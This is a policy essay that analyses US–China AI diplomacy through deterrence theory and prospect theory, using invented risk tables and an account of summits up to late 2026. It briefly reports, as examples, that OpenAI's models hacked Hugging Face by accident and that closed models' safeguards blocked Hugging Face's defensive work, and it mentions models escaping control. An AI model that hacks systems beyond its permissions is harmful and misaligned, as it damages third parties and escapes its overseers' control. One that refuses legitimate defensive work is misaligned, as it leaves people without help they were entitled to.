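If Washington needs to prove what an AI system can do, it could privately demonstrate it to a few Chinese officials who advise the leadership, and explain in the same meeting what it will not use the system for. It could begin with defensive abilities, such as finding and repairing flaws in US networks. Evidence that a lead is small is the easiest kind to share, because it reassures a calculating rival without humiliating a proud one.

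Gilpatric also wanted to reassure American allies, which a private briefing to Moscow would not have done. Washington could pair a private demonstration with separate briefings for its allies, but each one would make a leak more likely.

### Inspection and submission

A strict inspection system can look like submission, even if it reveals nothing that would help an attacker. In China, giving foreigners a right to enter national laboratories could remind people of the treaties that gave foreign powers special rights on Chinese soil during the "century of humiliation". Americans might dislike inspections just as much, since Patell and Guest note that a rival might need to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States to rule out secret data centres.

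Inspection is easier to accept when both sides undergo it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations imposed weapons inspections on Iraq as a defeated country, and Iraq obstructed them for years. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside an American plant in Utah. Neither government had to present the inspections as a defeat. The cases differ in many other ways, and one important difference is that Iraq had weapons programmes to hide, so we cannot tell from them how much reciprocity helped.

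For AI, the two governments could accept the same number of visits, use some inspectors from neutral countries and begin with chip counts, which require little access. Local staff could operate the monitoring equipment while foreign inspectors watched. These arrangements protect pride but weaken the checks, because local staff have more opportunity to tamper with equipment. Equal access also puts more of the leading country's secrets at risk, since it has more of them. If the resulting inspections would be too weak to detect a dangerous project in time, Washington should insist on stronger ones and look for other ways to protect China's standing.

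### Benefits that a giver can withdraw

Rationalist advice favours benefits that stop if the recipient breaks the deal. But loss aversion applies once the recipient regards a benefit as its own. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula, gaining 10 scores 7.6 and losing it later scores −17.1, so a leader who received the benefit and then lost it would be 9.5 points worse off than one who never received it.

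This makes the threat of withdrawal a stronger deterrent to cheating, but it also makes carrying out the threat more dangerous. A government that fears losing access to American models may be especially careful to keep its promises. If Washington cuts off access anyway, perhaps because of a mistaken report of cheating, that government will be more inclined to gamble.

An agreement can reduce this danger by specifying in advance what counts as a breach, who decides, and how much of the benefit stops. Washington could suspend new deliveries but let the recipient keep what it has already received. Hospitals and universities could keep their access during a dispute. A recipient that was counting on a delivery may still see its suspension as a loss, and a milder penalty does less to deter cheating. The penalty should therefore start small and grow only if the breach continues.

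A calculating government would accept a valuable one-sided gift, whatever people called it, as long as accepting did not make it look weak, but a government concerned with its standing may refuse to be treated as a charity case. Washington could therefore ask for something in return, such as Chinese research on AI safety or Chinese funding for a joint medical programme. China's contribution need not equal the gift in value, but it has to be useful enough that Chinese officials can defend the deal as an exchange.

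### Threats against a leader who already expects to lose

A threat of retaliation can deter a calculating government, but it may backfire if it makes a frightened one expect peace to leave it worse off. In the summer of 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil, hoping to restrain Japan. Japanese leaders feared they would run out of fuel and be at their enemies' mercy, and they attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

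*A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* (Berejikian 2002) keeps the usual account of what rivals can gain and lose, but replaces the calculating players with people who choose as prospect theory describes. This changes the conditions under which deterrence fails. An adviser therefore has to ask how the rival sees inaction. Wright (2025) describes a method US Strategic Command uses to set out what an adversary thinks it would gain and lose by acting and by holding back.

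Chinese strategists also regard deterrence as partly psychological. Wright quotes China's *Science of Military Strategy*, which describes strategic deterrence as aimed at an opponent's "psychology, cognition and decision-making system". American officials should therefore expect Beijing to examine any threat they make for a message about China's own position.

Defences avoid much of this conflict. In the earlier example, the leader attacks because there is a 0.5 chance of stopping the rival's AI programme without any loss. If spare data centres and quicker repairs reduce that chance to 0.4, attacking scores −52.4, compared with −44.9 for accepting the settlement. The leader then accepts, although nobody has made a threat or offered better terms. This is another reason to start early on the resilience that Mazarr recommends. Retaliatory threats can then be few and specific, and Washington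 can deliver them privately.

### Signs of which theory fits

The same government may calculate in one crisis and gamble in another, so an adviser has to judge its behaviour at the time. One sign is whether it responds to material terms or to wording and publicity. American negotiators could test this by improving only the terms of an offer, and later changing only its wording. If Beijing responds only to better terms, it is probably calculating. If new wording makes it willing to accept terms it had refused, it may be reacting to loss or humiliation.

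This sign is ambiguous because audience costs give a calculating leader reason to care about publicity too, and such a leader may feign offence to get a better deal. A leader driven by loss will also still respond to terms that reduce the loss. The test is more informative in private, where there is no audience to impress, but officials may object to private wording because they expect it to leak or set a precedent. Surveys help little, because they don't show whether a particular leader is sensitive to wording. Berejikian and colleagues, for example, found that rewording the possible outcomes of military options changed how much risk members of the public would accept.

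Another sign is a willingness to take bad odds. Japan's decision to attack the United States seems an obvious case. A policy document from September 1941 called it "well-nigh impossible" to expect an American surrender, but suggested that American opinion might change enough to end the war. *Deterrence and War Initiation Decisions* (Michaels 2022) collects three interpretations of the decision. Bruce Russett argued that stress kept Japanese leaders from analysing important questions, such as how the attack would affect Americans' will to fight. Scott Sagan argued that the leaders knew both options were bad and chose the less repugnant one. Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte used prospect theory to explain why the leaders took a large risk to avoid a loss.

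Historians with access to Japanese records still disagree, so an analyst should not expect to do better during a crisis. A calculating government will take poor odds if it thinks the alternative is worse, and odds that look poor to an outsider may look better to a government with secret weapons or better information. A reckless choice is stronger evidence of loss-driven behaviour if internal documents show that officials knew a safer option had a better expected outcome and rejected it because it meant accepting a certain loss.

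The adviser should also ask what the rival treats as normal. The rival's budgets and internal plans may reveal this, but a government that behaves as rationalist theories predict also makes plans, and its public speeches about rightful status may be a bargaining position.

Even a good estimate of how a government values its current position may not be precise enough to predict its decision. *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo* (Carlson and Dacey 2006) compares the two theories in a model of a government deciding whether to challenge a rival while its own position worsens. It shows that common claims about what prospect theory predicts in this situation are false under some conditions. The prediction depends both on whether the government values its current position as good or bad and on how that value compares with the other possible outcomes. *The Sensitivity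 of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008) adds that a very small change in the value of the current position can reverse the decision to make a threat. An adviser should therefore express a diagnosis as a probability and choose a policy that would not be disastrous if the diagnosis were wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose Washington can seek one of three agreements with Beijing. It could negotiate in public and demand strict verification. It could make a private deal that protects face but includes fewer checks. Or it could negotiate privately and then announce a verified agreement jointly. The table's risks of a Chinese attack are invented, and all cover the same period.

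| Agreement | Risk if the rival is calculating | Risk if loss drives the rival | Average risk if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and verified | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Private and face-saving | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Negotiated privately, announced jointly | 3% | 4% | 3.5% |

The public deal is safest with a calculating rival because it offers the strongest guarantees, but it is dangerous if the other leader sees it as a public defeat. The private deal avoids the humiliation but leaves more room for cheating. The joint announcement has slightly weaker guarantees than the public deal and a slightly higher risk of humiliation than the private one.

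Let *q* be the probability that loss drives the rival. In percentages, the average risks are:

- Public deal: 2 + 6*q*
- Private deal: 5 − 2*q*
- Joint announcement: 3 + *q*

The public deal is best if *q* is below 0.2, the joint announcement from 0.2 to about 0.67, and the private deal above that. An adviser who has no idea which theory fits should choose the joint announcement, because it is never more than one percentage point worse than the best choice for the rival Washington faces. The public deal could be five points worse and the private deal three.

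Ambiguous evidence will often leave that choice unchanged. Suppose the adviser starts with *q* at 0.3, then sees Beijing reject a good offer after an insulting speech in Congress. If a loss-driven government is twice as likely as a calculating one to do this, *q* rises to about 0.46, and the joint announcement is still best. The evidence would have to be nearly five times as likely from a loss-driven government to justify switching to the private deal. Evidence only about 1.7 times as likely from a calculating government would justify switching to the public deal.

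The recommendation is much more sensitive to the estimated risks. If the joint announcement is harder to arrange and both of its risks rise by one percentage point, to 4 and 5 percent, it is never the best choice. The public deal is then best when the probability that the rival is loss-driven is below 0.375, and the private deal is best above that. If instead careful wording reduces the public deal's risk with a loss-driven rival from 8 to 5 percent, the public deal is best up to a probability of 0.5. If better remote monitoring reduces the private deal's risk with a calculating rival from 5 to 4 percent, the private deal is best from 0.5 upwards. Improving an agreement can therefore matter as much as judging the rival's type more accurately.

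The example also limits how long an adviser should spend on the diagnosis. If the two kinds of rival are equally likely, knowing for certain which one Washington faced would let the adviser choose the right deal, public or private, and would lower the average risk of attack from 3.5 percent to 2.5 percent. If finding out took months and the delay added more than one percentage point to the risk, it would be better to make the joint offer now.

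The table gives every attack the same weight, but a government that has lost face in public may retaliate more violently than one that suspects cheating in private. If an attack after the public deal would do twice as much harm as an attack after either of the other options, the public deal's risks should be doubled, to 4 and 16 percent. The joint announcement would then be better than the public deal even if Washington were certain that the rival was calculating.

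## Judging US–China AI diplomacy by both theories

In September 2026 the United States and China did roughly what the worked example recommends when their officials negotiated an AI agreement in private and both governments then announced it. But the agreement had no verification and hardly any terms that could be verified. It was the fourth of five diplomatic steps on AI since 2024.

### From Geneva to Washington

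The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their technology and wanted the United Nations to take the main role in governing AI. The two sides issued separate accounts and announced no agreement.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi got further on one narrow point, affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the promise in nearly the same words. Neither could check whether the other was keeping it, and there was no penalty for breaking it. But it required neither side to give up anything it had, and it concerned a disaster both would suffer, so it was well framed by the standards of prospect theory.

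President Trump's first summit with Xi in 2026 took place in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University (2026) credited it with giving the two countries a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collected the views of specialists who were less sure what the new channels for consultation would achieve. The summit also took place amid considerable hostility. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

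Formal talks on AI resumed in Manhattan on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The negotiators did not discuss chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, were mainly responsible for economic policy, whereas diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks.

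Trump and Xi approved the result during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of the eight. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

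### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication to guard against the risks of AI and for AI to always remain under human control. The account doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions.

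Those claims come from interviews with American officials. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said on the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But in the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. That version might not cover a small, deniable cyberattack on a data centre. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding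 would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The Lima promise covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding seems to cover much more, but Beijing's account of the meeting leaves it out, and a future Chinese leader who ignored the understanding could point to that omission. The understanding would be worth more if the two governments published one agreed sentence stating it.

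It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November session. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November 2026". On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the accounts of the summit describe only the leaders' own conversation about AI. On 24 November, the Chinese news organisation Caixin still described the session as planned for that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

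### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

The September agreement left most of the channel's design open. Stan (2026) observed in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A week after the summit, the alert system was still a proposal in the headline of Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). In mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

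The two sides may have different incidents in mind. Bessent proposed alerts about incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, emphasized models that escape or go out of control more. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it suggested that the November session first define a major risk. The negotiators could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to do so. The encryption weaknesses that American companies announced in December would fit Bessent's description but not obviously the Chinese one, because no model had gone out of control.

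An accident in the summer of 2026 shows why such a channel could be useful. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If American models had hacked a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have suspected sabotage.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that Beijing at first thinks an accident and sabotage equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would warn Beijing before it noticed the damage in 80 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of sabotage operations, because an early warning would help the victim stop the attack. An early warning would then lower Beijing's estimate of the probability of sabotage from 50 percent to about 11 percent. A message sent after Beijing had found the damage would not change its estimate if a saboteur would also call the damage an accident.

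If no warning came, the probability of sabotage would rise to about 82 percent. So if Beijing expects the channel to work but nobody in Washington is on duty to send the warning, the channel could make an accident look more like an attack. An AI model that was hacking systems would leave even less time to find the right official than there was after the 2001 plane collision. The governments should not advertise the channel as a hotline until they have staffed and tested it.

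Economic officials negotiated it, which also matters. Bessent can reach the president, but the first people to learn of a runaway model will probably work at a company or a cybersecurity agency, and those who might retaliate work in the armed forces. The militaries' separate memorandum could fill part of this gap if its duty officers also received AI alerts.

### Did the wording do any work?

The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all of it. Beijing's announcement still called it "AI". Each government could therefore describe the same dialogue in its own terms, as each had done with the 2001 letter. This is harmless as long as both mean the same thing, but researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could claim that one caused by an ordinary chatbot was not a "super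 intelligence incident". A sentence defining the term would prevent this.

The two governments also describe their relationship differently. The White House fact sheet on the May summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), uses the phrase "fairness and reciprocity". Beijing's September list has "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Xi used the same three words in Shenzhen. The title of the American fact sheet from September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), again leaves out respect, and Bessent spoke in November of "balance and reciprocity". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman linked the AI dialogue to Beijing's three words in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials evidently care about the word "respect", and Washington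 loses nothing by letting them use it.

There is little sign, though, that the wording made any difference. The agreement committed neither country to restrict its AI, so a purely calculating government would have accepted it whatever it was called. Better evidence that wording matters would be a burdensome term that Beijing rejected under one description and accepted under another. The September texts, unlike the 2001 letter, are vague about what officials would need to know in an emergency.

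The honours the two leaders showed each other may have done more. Xi met Trump at the airport before the Shenzhen summit, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xi was returning Trump's reception of him in September, as Ng (2026) explained in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Such reciprocity lets both leaders appear as equals while their officials disagree. But Xi also had ordinary reasons to be a good host, including proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and a trade truce due to expire in January.

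The table scores each step from 0, for nothing, to 3, for roughly what the relevant theory recommends.

| Step | Commitment | Transparency | Benefit-sharing | Framing | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lima, November 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Washington, September 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

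These scores are rough judgements. Lima scores 1 for commitment because both governments published the promise. Shenzhen also scores 1 because its reported promise is broader, though its status is less certain. Washington scores only 1 for transparency because the incident channel was still a plan. Shenzhen loses points for framing and face because the United States tightened its chip controls just before the leaders met. Nobody has shared any benefits of AI, although the dialogue is supposed to cover them.

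The five steps score 4 of 45 points for the rationalist remedies and 16 of 30 for the psychological ones. Courtesy requires much less of a government than a promise with a penalty attached, and is easier to arrange in a three-day visit, so the scores don't show that the two governments prefer the psychological theory.

### Export controls on both sides

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 the best Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, which Bessent placed in the company's second tier. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power without importing chips.

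Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Kratsios's memo shows that officials also worry about theft, and a country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Cutting off Chinese companies' access to rented chips would also make chip counts a better measure of their computing power.

China restricts exports too. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendation, to its catalogue of restricted exports, so companies need a licence to transfer them abroad. Washington was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include the recommendation algorithm.

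Beijing has objected to the American controls but has not let them stop the talks. Loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg, and Xi criticised protectionism in a speech the day before he met Trump in Shenzhen. On 16 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries would affect the summit, which later went ahead. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive "small circles", as the news site Jiemian reported in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

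According to rationalist theory, chip controls that slow a rival only slightly can still lead it to start a war if power was already shifting against it. In the bargaining example, the declining state would still choose not to fight if its chance of winning were going to fall from 0.5 to 0.45. If chip controls lowered that chance to 0.4 instead, war next year would be worth 3 to it, and waiting would be worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, less than the 4 it could get by fighting now.

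The result changes if the declining state expects to recover. Suppose it believes that its own chip industry will restore its chance of winning to 0.5 in the year after next and keep it there. Even if it got nothing in the bad year, it would then expect a position worth 4 the year after, which is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the bad year. Waiting today would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24, so peace holds. The other state would lose its advantage, but it would still prefer peace in the bad year, when peace is worth 6.4 to it and war is worth 5.

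So the danger of chip controls depends on whether Beijing thinks they will put China behind for a while or for good. There are some signs that it expects the lag to be temporary. Bessent reported that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China built up its own chip industry. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, but Beijing's estimate matters more for the risk of attack. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators argue further controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

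Prospect theory implies that China should resent some parts of the American policy more than others. Refusing to sell China a better chip than it has ever been able to buy denies it a gain. Closing off rented computing takes away something Chinese companies were already using, so it should cause more resentment for the same amount of computing power. A company that had planned its next model around a rented data centre would feel the loss especially strongly. Washington could soften the change by letting existing contracts run until they expire, but this would give Chinese developers more time.

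The timing also risked embarrassing Xi, who was about to welcome the president whose government had announced the restrictions. Waiting until a few days after the summit might have been worse, because Xi would then have honoured a guest who was concealing bad news. Washington would do better to keep such announcements well away from summits and warn Beijing privately. It would also help if Washington said what further steps would depend on, since China could otherwise expect one restriction after another. Export officials will object that advance warning lets buyers stockpile chips, but giving only a day or two of notice could limit this.

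China's controls are unlikely to change the balance of power much, since the leading American laboratories do not rely on Chinese AI. Beijing could still offer to relax the controls in return for concessions on chips, and they may help it save face by showing that China, too, has technology worth restricting. But both countries' controls move them further from benefit-sharing, and a government that gets little from its rival's AI has less to lose by attacking it.

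### Does either side think a decisive lead is near?

Chinese leaders do not seem to expect imminent and permanent defeat. Mazarr found little sign of such an expectation in February 2026, and the small number of H200 orders suggests that Beijing is willing to accept slower progress now in return for independence later. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. China would have little reason to start such a long-term effort if it thought the contest would end next year.

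The evidence is thin, however, because Chinese leaders do not publish their private assessments. State media and commentators said in July that Washington had proposed AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Officials may believe this, or they may find the claim useful at home. Xi's request for looser chip controls and the state security minister's warning about American models suggest more anxiety, and the encryption discoveries of December may have added to it.

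American officials speak more openly about losing. Trump has said that beating China matters most in the AI race, according to Berkowitz, and he has resisted calls to slow down because China would catch up. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead. These statements fit loss aversion well. American officials treat leadership as their country's normal position, so a tie with China would feel like a defeat, even if Americans were much richer and safer than before. But the statements also fit a simple calculation that the leader in AI will have more military and economic power.

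The American claim that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind is in some tension with the claim that a short pause in American development would let China catch up. The first suggests that the United States could pause briefly and keep its lead, while the second implies that the lead is already small. Both can be true if chips matter less than algorithms, or if China can copy American models, but then chip controls will protect the lead less than their supporters hope. American negotiators ought to agree among themselves on how the claims fit together before deciding what to offer.

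The same test applies to both countries, though Americans who regard only Beijing as a possible attacker overlook this. If Washington came to believe that China would soon gain a permanent advantage, the United States would become the declining state and would be tempted to attack. Export controls are a peaceful way to slow such a shift, but if they seemed to be failing, sabotage might look like the next step.

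Chinese commentators may also take an American offer to talk as proof that Washington is losing, which would give American politicians a reason not to make such offers. Scheduling talks months in advance helps, because a routine meeting is weak evidence of who is ahead.

### Binding limits, modest channels or no talks

Some of the people building the most powerful AI want governments to go much further. On 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that governments should begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He said they should then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that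 the US–China dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a system.

Only binding limits of some kind would address the commitment problem, so this position has the better diagnosis. But neither government has offered to accept such limits. Two days before meeting Xi at the White House in September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day of the meeting, he posted that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Kratsios supports dialogue with China but says it must not drift towards global governance.

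Others fear that safety rules would entrench those already leading in AI. Pakistan warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become a way to deny countries technology. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his company tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model. He worries more about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about AI being powerful. An agreement between Washington and Beijing that restricted open models could leave third countries less protected and give them reason to evade it.

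Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for a more modest step, regular talks between Washington and Beijing. On trade, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments may likewise prefer to start with easier subjects, such as farm goods, because early results can build trust for harder ones. Regular talks would help most with the private-information problem, because each side would learn how the other describes an incident and whom to call. They would not stop a government that understood its rival perfectly but still feared what the rival would do with a decisive advantage.

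A third group thinks negotiation itself helps China. Frost's argument that Beijing will not slow down for Western concerns fits this view, and Kratsios's accusations of theft lend it some support. Chinese officials could use the talks to press for chips or learn how American companies test their models. They could also encourage Washington to relax while Chinese laboratories catch up.

Events so far do not support the fear about chips. Xi wanted looser chip controls, but the negotiators left the controls out of the September talks, and Washington tightened them two months later. The worry about testing is more serious. A method for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon may also show someone how to get that help. The two countries could share tests for accidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and withhold the details of tests for weapons. An incident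 alert would need to reveal even less. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit what the two sides exchange, but not to go without a channel.

### What fits present conditions

For now, the modest approach fits best, if the governments make it much more specific. Neither government seems to believe that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, and neither is ready to accept binding limits. The useful agreement they are most likely to reach is one that keeps an accident or a false alarm from starting a crisis. A calculating government would accept it because it would give up little, and a proud one could accept it because both sides would have the same duties.

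Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their officials could bring a one-page text that defines an incident by the harm it could cause, whatever the model is called. The text should name a 24-hour office in each country, set a deadline for the first warning, and require regular test messages. The two governments could also publish the Shenzhen promise about military decisions in identical words and say whether it covers cyberattacks. These steps would not require laboratory inspections.

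A written text would also make the arrangement depend less on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Patell and Guest's type-shift problem begins when either leader leaves office. A duty office and a published promise would not bind a successor tightly, but abandoning them would at least be a visible warning.

If Beijing believed that an American company was close to a decisive advantage, this advice would no longer be enough. An incident channel prevents misunderstandings, but a country can launch a preventive attack without misunderstanding its rival. Chip controls would also become more dangerous, because China could no longer count on its own industry catching up later. Washington would need promises with real penalties for breaking them, a share of the benefits that China could keep, and data centres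 that could survive an attack. Each of these takes longer to arrange than a crisis is likely to last, so officials should design them now, even if no one is willing to sign an agreement yet.

If Washington were the frightened side, it would want similar guarantees from Beijing. China's leaders face no independent legislature or courts that could hold them to a promise, so their guarantees would have to rely more on deposits abroad and outside monitoring. American and Chinese researchers could start working on that problem in the dialogue without either government admitting that it expects to fall behind.

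An adviser can watch for signs of the change in belief. A sudden Chinese rush to buy H200s after months of few orders would suggest that Beijing no longer thought it had time to wait for its own chips. More Chinese attempts to map the power supplies and networks of American data centres would be a worse sign, especially if Chinese officials also stopped attending routine talks. Beijing, in turn, might watch for new US legal authority to disrupt foreign AI projects, or for official American speeches that described a deadline for winning.
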